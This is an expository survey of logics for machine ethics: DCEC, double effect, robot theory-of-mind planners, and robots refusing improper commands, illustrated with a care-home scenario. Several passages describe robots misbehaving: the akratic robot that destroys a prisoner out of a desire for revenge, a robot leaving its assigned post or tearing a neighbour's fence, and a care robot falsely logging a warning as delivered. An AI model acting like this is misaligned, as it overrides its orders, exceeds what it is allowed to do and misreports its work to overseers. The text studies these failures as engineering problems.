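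## The deontic cognitive event calculus, worked through

Unlike SocialBot, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) has modal operators for mental states. It expresses knowledge, belief, speech and obligation in a single language, along with perception, desire and intention, and attaches a time to each. In 2008, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord introduced the family of logics it belongs to. They wanted to model the false-belief task, in which someone has to predict what a person with an outdated belief will do. Bringsjord's group, the RAIR Lab, has since published several versions with slightly different rules.

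### Sorts, events and times

Every term in DCEC belongs to a sort, much as variables in many programming languages have types:

| Sort | Example in the care home |
|---|---|
| Agent | The robot r, nurse 2 |
| Moment | 8:10 |
| Action type | Warning somebody, whoever does it |
| Action | The robot's warning, action(r, warn) |
| Event | Any action, or something nobody does, such as a power cut |
| Fluent | A condition that can start and end, such as "the drug is stopped" |

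The event calculus forms the core of the system. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, make its axioms common knowledge among all agents. The central one is:

happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → holds(f, t₂)

If event e starts fluent f at t₁, f still holds at a later time t₂ unless f has been "clipped", meaning another event ended it in between. So if the doctor stops Mrs Hall's drug at 8:00 and nothing ends the stop order, the drug is still stopped at 8:10.

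The modal operators take an agent and a time. K(r, 8:10, φ) means that the robot knows φ at 8:10, and φ can contain times of its own, so the robot can know at 8:10 what the doctor did at 8:00. The obligation operator has four places:

O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))

At time t, agent a has a duty, if φ is the case, to perform an action of type α at time t′. For the robot, φ could be "nurse 2 does not know about the stop order" and α could be warning her. The 2017 version also allows "not" before "happens", so it can express prohibitions too.

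The star marks the first person. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, thinking that another shopper was making the mess. He had no reason to stop and rearrange his trolley until he realised that the torn bag was his own. Similarly, a robot may believe that the robot in the day room ought to warn nurse 2 but do nothing, because it does not realise that it is the robot in the day room.

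Since the fourth place takes an action, O K_n2 p has no direct translation. The designer has to replace a duty to know with a duty to do something, such as asking or telling, which avoids the paradox of the guard and the robbery. But the RAIR Lab does not always follow its own grammar. In the trolley study below, the fourth place contains a state of affairs (that two people do not die) rather than an action.

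### The main rules

The appendix to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* lists these rules, among others. Perc stands for perceiving and C for common knowledge:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Whoever perceives φ knows φ | Perc(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ) |
| Whoever knows φ believes φ | K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ) |
| Whatever anyone knows is true | From K(a, t, φ), infer φ |
| If φ is common knowledge, everyone knows that everyone knows it, to any depth | From C(t, φ), infer K(a, t₁, K(b, t₂, φ)) and so on, for times no earlier than t |
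| An agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, and goes on knowing it | From K(a, t₁, Γ) and a proof of φ from Γ, infer K(a, t₂, φ), for t₂ no earlier than t₁ |

The last rule also has a version for belief. The first two rules are themselves common knowledge, so the robot can work out that nurse 1 knows that anyone who sees the chart knows what is on it. None of the published rules turns an event, such as an announcement to a full room, into common knowledge, so the designer has to add that separately.

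Combining the closure rule with the event calculus can lead the robot to a false conclusion. To conclude at 8:10 that the drug is still stopped, the robot has to assume that nothing has ended the stop order, which the event calculus allows if the robot has no record of such an event. But the doctor may have withdrawn the order in the corridor at 8:05. If so, and if the closure rule covers conclusions that rest on such assumptions, the robot "knows" that the drug is stopped. It then follows by the third rule that the drug is stopped, which is false. A designer can avoid this by letting default assumptions produce beliefs but not knowledge.

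### From a duty to an intention

DCEC connects obligation to behaviour through one rule with three premises:

1. The agent believes the condition: B(a, t, φ).
2. The agent believes that it has the duty under that condition: B(a, t, O(a\*, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))).
3. The agent does have that duty: O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′)).

The conclusion is that the agent knows that it intends to perform the action: K(a, t, I(a\*, t, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))), where I stands for intention. The rule never turns a conditional duty into a plain one, as factual detachment does. It goes straight to an intention, and the result depends on the agent's state of mind:

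| The agent's situation | Does the rule yield an intention? |
|---|---|
| Does not believe the condition | No |
| Wrongly believes the condition | Yes |
| Has the duty but does not believe so | No |
| Wrongly believes that it has the duty | No |
| Has the duty, believes the condition and the duty, but does not want to act | Yes |

The first three rows are plausible. A robot that wrongly thinks nurse 2 has not heard will intend to warn her, which does little harm. The fourth row is a problem when the robot predicts other people. If nurse 2 wrongly believes that she ought to give Mrs Hall the drug at nine, she will presumably intend to give it, but the robot can't conclude this from the rule. To predict what she will do, it needs a rule without the third premise, like the one that Govindarajulu and colleagues used for goals in 2019.

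The last row is worse, because another rule in the version of Bello and colleagues makes an unwilling agent act. Under that rule, whoever intends to do something perceives itself doing it. Suppose nurse 2 learns that she gave Mrs Hall the forbidden drug, knows that she ought to report it and says nothing. The robot can then reason as follows:

1. She believes the condition and the duty, and she has the duty, so she intends to report it.
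2. She intends to report it, so she perceives herself reporting it.
3. Whoever perceives something knows it, and whatever anyone knows is true, so she reports it.

But she did not report it, so the robot's records now contradict each other. With these rules, DCEC cannot consistently describe somebody who knowingly neglects a duty to act. Prohibitions do not cause this problem, because the rule about perceiving one's own action does not apply to refraining. The philosopher R. M. Hare held a similar view of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he thought it impossible to do one thing while genuinely holding that one ought to do another. A robot that has to record breaches needs weaker rules. Bello and colleagues also give a weaker rule, under which an intention leads to action only if the agent is not already carrying out some other action.

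Intentions can come from sources other than duty. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a lecture by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), showed a small humanoid robot that dives to save a figure called Bert. The robot knows that it has no duty to dive, that the payoff of diving is above a set threshold, and that the payoff of not diving is below it. From this it infers that diving is praiseworthy and goes beyond duty, so it forms an intention to dive and then dives.

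### Akratic robots

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue that a badly engineered robot could suffer from a version of it without having any feelings. Their example is Robert, a humanoid robot that small wheeled machines called sparkbots have knocked over and damaged in the past. Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot it meets, and it has captured one. It acts akratically if eight conditions hold:

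1. It believes that it ought to hold the prisoner.
2. It desires to destroy the prisoner.
3. Destroying the prisoner rules out holding it.
4. It knows this.
5. Its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It destroys the prisoner.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes that it ought to have held the prisoner.

Most of these translate directly into DCEC. "Overrides" becomes two formulas, one for Robert's intending to destroy the prisoner and one for his not intending to hold it. "Because of" requires two tests outside the language. The destruction must follow from Robert's stored formulas with the desire included, and must not follow without it. Daniel Thero, one of the four authors, later described the eighth condition as something one "might add" to the definition, so it may not be essential. Thero (2024) links it to regret.

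The definition can conflict with the same paper's rule about duties and intentions. Suppose that Robert has the duty, believes that its condition holds, and still believes it has the duty when it acts. The rule then implies that Robert intends to hold the prisoner, but the fifth condition requires that it does not intend to. A consistent description of Robert has to drop one of these assumptions or weaken the rule.

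Bringsjord and colleagues trace such behaviour to the way engineers add functions to a robot. Robert began as a rescue robot with a module for self-defence, and its handlers later installed another for managing detainees. Neither module caused problems when tested alone. The researchers propose an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the robot's higher-level modules and its sensors and motors. Ideally, this layer checks plans and actions and certifies every change to the modules. Robert destroyed the sparkbot in a first demonstration but not in a second, where an ethical layer was in control. The researchers assumed the desire for revenge from the start, so the demonstrations show that a robot can meet the definition and that a check can stop it, but not how often modules would clash in practice. The advice to test modules together still seems sound. In the care home,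 "fetch what nurses ask for" and "keep residents' records private" might each pass a test alone but together send nurse 2 off with the box and no warning.

### Rules instead of possible worlds

DCEC defines its operators through inference rules alone, an approach called *proof-theoretic semantics*, rather than through possible worlds. Bello and colleagues object mainly that possible worlds produce odd models of belief, desire and intention, and that they require psychologically implausible assumptions, since each world settles every question. Rules in the style of natural deduction, the step-by-step way mathematicians write proofs, also resemble how people justify their conclusions. This could help a robot explain itself, and the RAIR Lab's publication list (2022) includes a paper by Giancola and Bringsjord on turning proofs in modal logic into explanations in ordinary language.

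Rules are also easier to change one at a time. DCEC's closure rule makes agents logically omniscient, as possible worlds do, but a designer can weaken that rule without changing the others. Some calculi related to DCEC limit how deeply operators can nest, which would be sensible when modelling a tired nurse's reasoning.

Critics can reply that a list of rules need not define anything coherent. The logician Arthur Prior made this point in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". One rule lets you infer "A tonk B" from A, and another lets you infer B from "A tonk B", so with both you can derive any sentence from any other. The RAIR Lab permits any new operator that has "appropriate inference schemata", so much depends on what counts as appropriate. Nuel Belnap gave the usual answer to Prior, that new rules must not make anything new provable in the old vocabulary, but somebody has to check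 this for each extension.

One of DCEC's own rules shows why such checks matter. Under this rule, an agent who knows "if φ then ψ" at time t₁ and knows φ at time t₂ also knows ψ at time t₃. The published versions put no condition on the order of the three times. Suppose nurse 2 will learn p tomorrow. She knows the trivial truth "if p then p" at all times, so by this rule she knows p today. Everybody would already know whatever they will ever learn. The intended rule presumably requires t₃ to be no earlier than t₁ or t₂, and this condition is easy to add. But a designer who had to draw a model of the rule, with worlds for today and tomorrow, would probably have noticed that it was missing. A model can also show that a conclusion does *not* follow, whereas with rules alone a designer may know only that the search for a proof has failed.

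### Double effect and the two trolleys

The most detailed application of DCEC is to the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle about acts with both good and bad effects. It permits some harm as a side effect but not as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turn it into conditions that a program can check:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden |
| F2 | The net value of its effects is above a set threshold |
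| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | The agent intends none of the bad effects |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one |

The program treats F1 and F3b as met if it cannot prove the opposite. (The printed formula for F1 has an extra "not", apparently by mistake.) A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all, requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the study leaves it out. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) addresses such reasoning in DCEC.

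F4 needs a definition of "means". The program takes everything the agent knows about the situation and deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, a thrown stone is a means to a broken window, because the window stays whole if the stone is removed.

The test cases are two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for two people on track 1, at positions 4 and 5. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills that person. Each death has a value of −1, so in both cases one death instead of two is an improvement of 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The agent has a duty to save the two people, so by the rule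 about duties and intentions, it intends to save them. The cases differ on F4 because switching still saves the two if we delete the third person, whereas in the second case nothing would then stop the trolley.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
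| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Permitted | Not permitted, because F4 fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. The verdicts match the doctrine, and according to the study, people's choices in such dilemmas do too. But the simulation covers only two of the 19 trolley problems that psychologists used in the experiments the study draws on. It shows that a program can check the conditions quickly in a world described by about forty formulas, far fewer than a care home would need.

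The definition of "means" is the weakest part. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object, and in medicine both effects nearly always involve the same patient. Suppose a painkiller relieves Mrs Hall's pain and also makes her drowsy. If the program deletes every formula that mentions Mrs Hall, it also deletes the fact that she takes the painkiller, so nothing relieves her pain. Her drowsiness then appears to count as a means to the relief, and F4 would forbid the medicine. A better test would delete only the drowsiness.

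Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to use the conditions to check systems that do not run on logic. This requires access to the system's intentions and prohibitions. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill this one, so only the other meets the conditions. Nobody can check a complete black box this way. One could ask the system what it intends, but the check would then depend on whether it answers truthfully.

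### A robot that hears its own voice

The rule about duties requires the agent to have beliefs about itself in the first person. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues used a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi to test whether a robot could gain this kind of self-knowledge. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Two of the pills make a robot unable to speak and three do nothing. A tester asks each robot which kind it received, and the robots have to prove their answers.

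The team used three Nao humanoid robots. A tap on the head stood in for the pill, and the researchers had secretly muted two of the robots. Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill. All three failed, and each tried to say "I don't know", but only the third, R3, made a sound. R3 heard itself, added this to its knowledge and tried again:

1. Whoever takes a dumbing pill cannot speak afterwards.
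2. I have just spoken.
3. So I did not take a dumbing pill.

R3 then announced that it now knew the answer and could prove it. Its first answer resembles the warning "You don't know this, but Mrs Hall must not have the drug", because each becomes false when it is heard. The times in the formulas are slightly odd, though, because R3 proves that it knew the answer at time t₄, the same time at which it said it did not know.

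Line 2 has to be in the first person, because "R3 has just spoken" would be no use to a robot that did not know it was R3. The test shows that DCEC can represent this difference and that a real robot can act on it. It shows much less about how a robot acquires the knowledge in line 2. In a simulated version of the test, the researchers gave R3 that line as a ready-made formula. In the physical version, the other two robots were silent, so R3 did not have to tell its own voice from theirs. The result also does not show that R3 is conscious of itself. Bringsjord believes that no machine can be, because genuine self-consciousness would require subjective experience, and he describes the work as engineering to pass a test. Some of his co-authors may disagree. The result is compatible with either view, because the proof would be valid whether or not R3 experienced anything.

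A care robot could use the same inference to check that it has done its duty. If its loudspeaker has failed, it may run its warning routine and log the warning as delivered even though nurse 2 heard nothing. It can avoid this mistake by logging the warning only after it hears itself say it, though it still won't know whether she was listening.

Bello and colleagues describe a case in which a robot needs to know whether an action was its own. Once the robot intends to help an injured comrade, a virus forces it to attack him instead. The robot perceives its own attack and knows what attacks do, so by a simple rule for recognising intentions it concludes that it intended the attack. It now ascribes to itself intentions both to help and to harm. They fix this by having the robot treat an effect as its own doing only if it formed the intention in the first person, perceives itself acting, and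 knows of no other event that would have had that effect. With this rule and a way to monitor and control its own actions, the simulated robot foils the attack.

### Undecidability, uncertainty and duties entered by hand

First-order logic is undecidable, which means no program can determine, for every set of premises, whether a given conclusion follows. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if none does. DCEC contains first-order logic and so has the same limitation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software face the same problem and manage it, and because a prover can reuse stored patterns of proof.

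This is a fair reply for conclusions that a robot needs to prove, but F1 and F3b require that *no* proof exists. In practice the robot will stop searching after some time and treat the action as allowed. A robot that searches for ten seconds would then miss a prohibition that takes eleven to prove. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, proposed the opposite default, under which robots perform only actions they can prove permissible. That is safer when the robot is about to hand over a drug, but less safe when it ought to speak, because it will say nothing if it runs out of time. The designer should probably choose the default separately for each kind of action.

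A faster kind of reasoning can also run before DCEC. In the architecture for Robert, a fast and shallow layer examines each situation and passes on only those that seem ethically significant. The next layer looks for similar past cases, and DCEC runs if that fails. This saves time, but DCEC never runs on a problem that the first layer misses, and that layer could miss nurse 2's request for a box because it looks routine. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020) instead rebuilds DCEC's main concepts as an ontology in OWL, a less expressive language for knowledge on the web. Each agent's beliefs go into a separate named graph, so two agents can contradict each other without making the whole store inconsistent. Vacura applies the ontology to the navigation of self-driving vehicles.

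The 2017 version of DCEC also cannot express uncertainty. If the anaesthetist thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her patient has eaten, the robot can only represent her as believing that he has or not believing it, so it cannot calculate what she ought to do. Yet the paper holds that the perceived chance of success helps to determine what an agent intends, which explains why few people who would like to win a million dollars intend to. Bello and colleagues mention that other versions have nine levels of strength for beliefs and axioms for probability, but the version whose rules they print has neither. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using inconsistent reports from others, as a robot would if the doctor told it one thing and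 nurse 1 another.

Finally, somebody has to write the duties down. In the trolley study, the duty to save the two people is a premise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive it from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save. This justifies the comparison with those subjects but does not help a robot in a new situation. Learning might fill part of this gap, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) explores learning within DCEC. One advantage of writing duties by hand is that the staff of a care home can read the list and object to it. DCEC can also be useful without duties. The smart meeting room of Peveler and colleagues works out who has missed what without using the obligation operator.

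### Duties that actions create

Some duties follow from what the agent itself has just done. If the robot unlocks the medicine cabinet, it ought to lock it again. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, build a logic around such cases. The situation calculus represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it, so do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in situation s. Their obligation operator uses possible worlds, with situations in the role of the worlds:

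Oblg(φ, s) means that φ is true in every situation s′ that is acceptable from the standpoint of s.

The designer pairs certain actions with the duties they create. In Kalala and colleagues' example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked, and locking it creates a duty to notify a manager. An axiom specifies how each action changes the set of acceptable situations. Walking to the door doesn't change existing duties, unlocking it adds one, and notifying the manager ends one. A duty persists until something fulfils it, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that leaves it unchanged. DCEC's published rules make knowledge and belief persist over time, but not obligation, so a designer using DCEC has to state when each duty applies.

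To answer a question about duties after a series of actions, the program uses *regression*. It replaces a question about the situation after the last action with an equivalent one about the situation before it, and repeats this until it reaches the initial situation. No actions are left at that point, so the program can answer the remaining question with ordinary modal logic. Kalala and colleagues outline a proof that regression preserves the answer, but do not report an implementation.

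The axiom seems to go wrong when a duty ends. Once the agent has notified the manager, notifying him should no longer be obligatory, so Kalala and colleagues keep only the acceptable situations in which nobody has notified him. But whatever is true in all acceptable situations is obligatory, so it is now obligatory that nobody has notified him. Keeping some situations in which someone has notified him and some in which nobody has would have ended the duty without creating the opposite one.

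The two systems also treat knowledge differently. Kalala and colleagues adapt their method from earlier work on actions that give an agent knowledge, but their logic has no knowledge operator, and its obligation operator does not name an agent. In their logic, if the robot unlocks the cabinet by bumping into a switch, the duty to lock it arises whether or not the robot has noticed. In DCEC the robot could have that duty too, but it would not intend to lock the cabinet until it believed the cabinet was open. The situation calculus version can therefore express that the robot has left a duty unfulfilled, but not that it did so out of ignorance. It also has no rules yet for what the robot ought to do after breaking a duty, such as telling the nurses that the cabinet stood open for an hour, though Kalala and colleagues plan to add them.

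## Keeping track of beliefs and norms on working systems

To warn nurse 2, a robot must notice that she was out of the room when the doctor spoke, and remember this until she comes back. Researchers have built robots that track people's beliefs in this way about cubes, bowls and phone chargers. These robots have no way to represent norms, while the robots designed to refuse improper commands do represent norms but don't track what people believe.

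### The false-belief task

Psychologists use a story about two girls to test whether a child can track another person's beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", because Sally did not see the move. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tasks of this kind in 1983.

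This is a first-order task, because Sally's mistake is about the marble. In a second-order task, someone is mistaken about another person's belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. Sally is right about where the marble is, but Anne wrongly believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Anne's belief is written as B_Anne B_Sally In(marble, basket).

### A robot that passes it

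By 2014, several groups had built robots or virtual characters that passed first-order tasks. Most of these systems kept a separate list of beliefs for each person and updated a list only when that person could see the event. Nested lists could represent beliefs about beliefs, but none of these groups had used them. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) used a logic that handles beliefs of any order.

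The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid from SoftBank, with two extra depth cameras beside it. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. Software recognised faces and body positions, and printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. The program used simple rules to infer events from positions. If a person's hand came close enough to a cube, it recorded that the person had picked the cube up. If that cube then disappeared at the opening of a box, it recorded that the person had put the cube inside. The program also recorded who came in and who left, and assumed that people in the room together could see each other.

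The robot stored everyone's beliefs in a possible-worlds model and updated it with a simple form of product update that has only two events, the action and nothing happening. Every world therefore gets two copies, one changed by the action and one unchanged. From the new actual world, which is a changed copy, people who saw the action have arrows to changed worlds, and everyone else has arrows to unchanged ones.

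Suppose A puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves, and then B moves it to box 2. The two worlds that matter at the end are the actual one, where the cube is in box 2, and one where it is in box 1. A's only arrow from the actual world leads to the second world, so A believes the cube is in box 1. If somebody asks aloud, "Where does A believe the red cube is?", the program looks for every x that makes B_A In(red, x) ("A believes the red cube is in x") true and answers "box 1".

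Fifty people who did not know the robot played the two roles in 25 runs, and the robot identified the false belief correctly every time. In most runs, however, the cameras missed an action, usually because a fast movement blurred a cube's marker, and somebody had to repeat it. The perfect score therefore shows that the logic works when the robot has seen every action.

Dissing and Bolander also designed a second-order task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot without changing the program:

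1. The red cube is in box 1, and A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But A did not see B's move and knows that B did not see A's move, so A wrongly believes that B believes the cube is in box 1. The robot correctly answered questions about both levels of belief. Dissing and Bolander believed that no robot had passed a higher-order task before.

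The robot can also use these beliefs to decide when to speak. If person i says, "I have come to pick up the red cube", the program searches for a box x such that In(red, x) ∧ ¬B_i In(red, x). If it finds one, the robot tells the person where the cube is. Otherwise, the robot stays silent. It does something similar when a person reaches for a box that does not contain what they think it does.

As built, this system cannot represent nurse 2 as unsure whether the drug is allowed. It starts from a single world, and each update leaves every person with exactly one arrow out of each world, so anyone who does not believe that the cube is in box 2 believes that it is not. The robot could represent nurse 2 as wrongly sure that the drug is allowed, but to represent her as unsure, the designer would have to start with more worlds or add events with uncertain outcomes. Dissing and Bolander also assume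 that the robot itself has no false beliefs. If nurse 1 passed on the warning in a corridor that the cameras do not cover, the robot would tell nurse 2 something she already knew. They point out that their type of model cannot describe how a person recovers from a false belief, as nurse 2 should after a warning, and they recommend models that rank worlds by plausibility for this purpose.

The logic has no operator for obligation. Its designers programmed the robot to correct mistakes that matter to somebody's task and otherwise keep quiet. The robot follows this rule but cannot compare it with another, such as respecting a resident's wish for privacy.

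### Planning help from mistaken beliefs

In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) had a Pepper robot work out what a person was trying to do and plan how to help. Their planner uses the KD45 axioms for belief, so it can represent people's mistaken beliefs. An earlier robot planner based on S5 could represent only knowledge.

In their main example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too. The robot then reasons as follows:

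1. Alice comes back and takes a can of soup. This step would be pointless if she wanted coffee, so her goal is probably to make soup.
2. Given what she believes, she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1. This plan will fail.
3. Given what the robot believes, she should look in cabinet 2. This plan will work.
4. The robot looks for the cheapest actions of its own after which it and Alice will agree about whether each plan works.

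The robot can tell Alice where the bowl is, or move it back to cabinet 1. But the fourth step originally allowed a third solution, in which the robot tells Alice that the bowl is not in cabinet 1 and then hides it somewhere new. Both plans would then fail, and the robot and Alice would agree on this, but Alice would have no bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore added the condition that both the robot and the person must believe that at least one plan works.

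Two further examples depend on where people are looking. In one, Alice sits with her back to a phone charger while Bob takes it away, and the robot fetches a spare. In the other, Bob wants to tell Alice about Eve's birthday party without Eve finding out. He thinks Eve has gone, but the robot sees her just outside the open door, so it closes the door. Bob's goal is B_Alice s ∧ ¬B_Eve s, where s is the secret. This goal has the same form as a confidentiality rule, so the planner could work towards keeping one. But the researchers entered the goal by hand because the robot could not infer it from what Bob said.

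To find out what people thought of such help, they showed viewers videos of a robot with either a full or a deficient theory of mind. The reported statistics imply that 39 viewers saw the first robot and 41 saw the second. In all three scenes, viewers rated the first robot higher for recognising, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts, and for being helpful. If we pick one viewer from each group at random, the first robot gets the higher rating 73 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the scene and the question (counting ties as half).

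The videos show what the robot would ideally do but don't demonstrate its reliability. The researchers programmed its arm movements in advance, paused the recording to put the charger in its hand, and closed the door themselves. The planning was real, and each cycle took less than a second, which was fast enough for the simplified scenes.

The planner has goals but no norms. It does not check whether Alice is entitled to the bowl, or whether Bob moved it for a good reason. In the care home, it would help a nephew find Mrs Hall's medical file as readily as it would help a nurse find a thermometer. It would also help nurse 2 find the forbidden drug. A designer could remove some of these plans by giving the robot extra goals, such as "the nephew does not believe that Mrs Hall is on dialysis". But a goal does not record who made the rule, whom it binds or who has broken it.

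Other groups have since moved this reasoning into the robot's long-range planning, so that it can anticipate that someone who steps into the next room will miss a change. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) models people's mental states partly to reduce false beliefs when people and robots work together, which can include false beliefs about the robot. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), a robot chooses actions that make its goal obvious to an observer. This requires a second-order model of what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do, which again contains goals but no norms. The clearest plan is often not the most efficient one, so the designer has to balance clarity against efficiency.

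### What the record-keeping costs

In Dissing and Bolander's system, every action can double the number of worlds. The ten actions in the program's record of the second-order task could have turned one world into 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Only four of these were still reachable from the actual world, and the program ignored the rest. This reduction is large when a few people share most of their beliefs, but it would be smaller in a care home where thirty people come and go all day and each misses different events.

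Lorini and Romero give the general result that a model in dynamic epistemic logic can grow exponentially with the number of private events. Public announcements do not cause this growth, because everyone hears them and the model does not need a copy for those who missed them. Deciding whether a formula of the full logic can be true also takes exponential time in the worst case (the problem is NEXPTIME-complete).

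The number of possible statements also grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, even though some of them are equivalent. Suppose there are ten basic facts and three people. Each fact can be true or false, which gives 20 statements. Putting "a believes that" or "a does not believe that" in front of each statement, for each person a, multiplies the number by six. This gives 120 statements about beliefs, 720 about beliefs about beliefs, and 4,320 one level higher. With six people, the last figure would be 34,560.

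In small test problems, Shvo and colleagues' program recognised the person's plan in under 1.5 seconds and found a way to help in under 2.5 seconds. In more complex delivery and warehouse problems, the second step alone took up to five minutes. In earlier work, the same planner ran out of memory when the nesting was deep enough. This matters less if a robot rarely needs deep nesting, and most of the care home's cases use at most three levels. But a robot that takes five minutes to work out that nurse 2 needs a warning will usually give it too late.

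### Three ways to spend less

The planner of Shvo and colleagues saves computation by restricting how it represents beliefs. It describes a situation with a set of statements, each made up of one basic fact preceded by any number of "not" and "agent a believes that", up to a fixed depth. No statement may contain "or". With these restrictions, the program can update beliefs in polynomial time and translate the whole problem into a form that an ordinary planner can solve without any special machinery for beliefs. Each action also has a condition for noticing it, such as being in the kitchen, and any agent who meets the condition comes to believe the action's effects.

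Without "or", the robot cannot represent some common situations. When nurse 2 watches through a window as the doctor tells nurse 1 whether the drug is forbidden, nurse 2 knows that nurse 1 now believes either p or ¬p. No set of the permitted statements expresses this, B_n2(B_n1 p ∨ B_n1 ¬p), so the robot cannot represent why nurse 2 would ask nurse 1 rather than someone else.

A program that uses belief bases, the sets of sentences with which Lorini and Romero define explicit belief, does not have to copy worlds. When nurse 1 hears something privately, the program adds a sentence to nurse 1's base and leaves the other bases unchanged. Beliefs can be nested to any depth and can contain "or". In the version with actions, deciding whether a formula can be true takes memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. It may still take exponential time, but private events no longer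 make the problem harder. This logic has no obligation operator either.

Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *TOMA*, propose keeping fewer beliefs in use. A robot that works with people for months will collect thousands of beliefs about them, and searching them all before every decision is impractical. Their agent therefore groups beliefs into broader concepts, such as trust, and bases its decisions on those. Social roles and norms supply the rules for forming the concepts. In their example, a computer agent A and a human doctor D disagree about a diagnosis:

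| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| A knows that D is a doctor | K_A Doctor(D) |
| A knows that they are working together on a medical case | K_A Collaborate(A, D) |
| A believes that it trusts doctors with whom it works on such cases | B_A(Doctor(D) ∧ Collaborate(A, D) → Trust(A, D)) |
| So A believes that it trusts D | B_A Trust(A, D) |

A separate rule tells the agent what to do with the result, such as accepting D's diagnosis instead of consulting a third doctor. The agent can also estimate whether D trusts it. This may need a different rule, since D may first want to see that the agent communicates well. The agent does not update these concepts after every event, so it can miss small changes.

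This approach saves work by ignoring details that sometimes matter. An agent that trusts the doctor because of her role would accept her instruction even if she had mixed up two residents. Erdogan and colleagues also use the combination of S5 and KD45 that cannot represent somebody who wrongly believes she knows something. Yet a doctor who is confidently wrong is one of the most likely causes of a disagreement about a diagnosis.

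Norms play a larger part here than in the other systems, but they only affect which rules are chosen. The language has operators for knowledge (K) and belief (B) but none for obligation (O), so the agent can act on a rule that came from a norm but cannot state that somebody has a duty or has neglected one.

### Robots that refuse

Norms are explicit in work on when a robot should turn down a command. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, set out five conditions that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for accepting one. Applied to nurse 2's request for the box, they give:

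| Condition | Nurse 2's request |
|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | Yes |
| It is physically able to do it | Yes |
| It is free to do it now | Yes |
| Its role obliges it to do this for this person | Yes, because she is a nurse |
| Doing it would violate no norm | No, because the doctor has forbidden the drug |

In one of their own examples, also set in a care home, a resident asks the robot to come and help in his room. The robot agrees without checking the fourth condition and leaves the common area, where it was supposed to stay. In another, a contractor asks for one more plank and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence, which violates the fifth condition.

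The speaker's beliefs become relevant when the robot decides how to refuse; none of the five conditions mentions them. Briggs and colleagues recommend that the robot consider whether the person knew the request was improper, drawing on a theory of blame by Malle and others. On that theory, people blame somebody for an unintended violation only if that person should have prevented it and could have done so. A robot that rebuked nurse 2 for requesting a forbidden drug would blame her even though she may have had no way of knowing it was forbidden.

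Experiments suggest that people respond to a robot's objections. In one series, people told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of drink cans, including a red one that it had just finished building. The robot protested about the red tower and showed signs of distress, though it would give in after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before it gave in. A hidden person was controlling the robot, which did no moral reasoning, so the experiments didn't test whether a robot can tell when to refuse.

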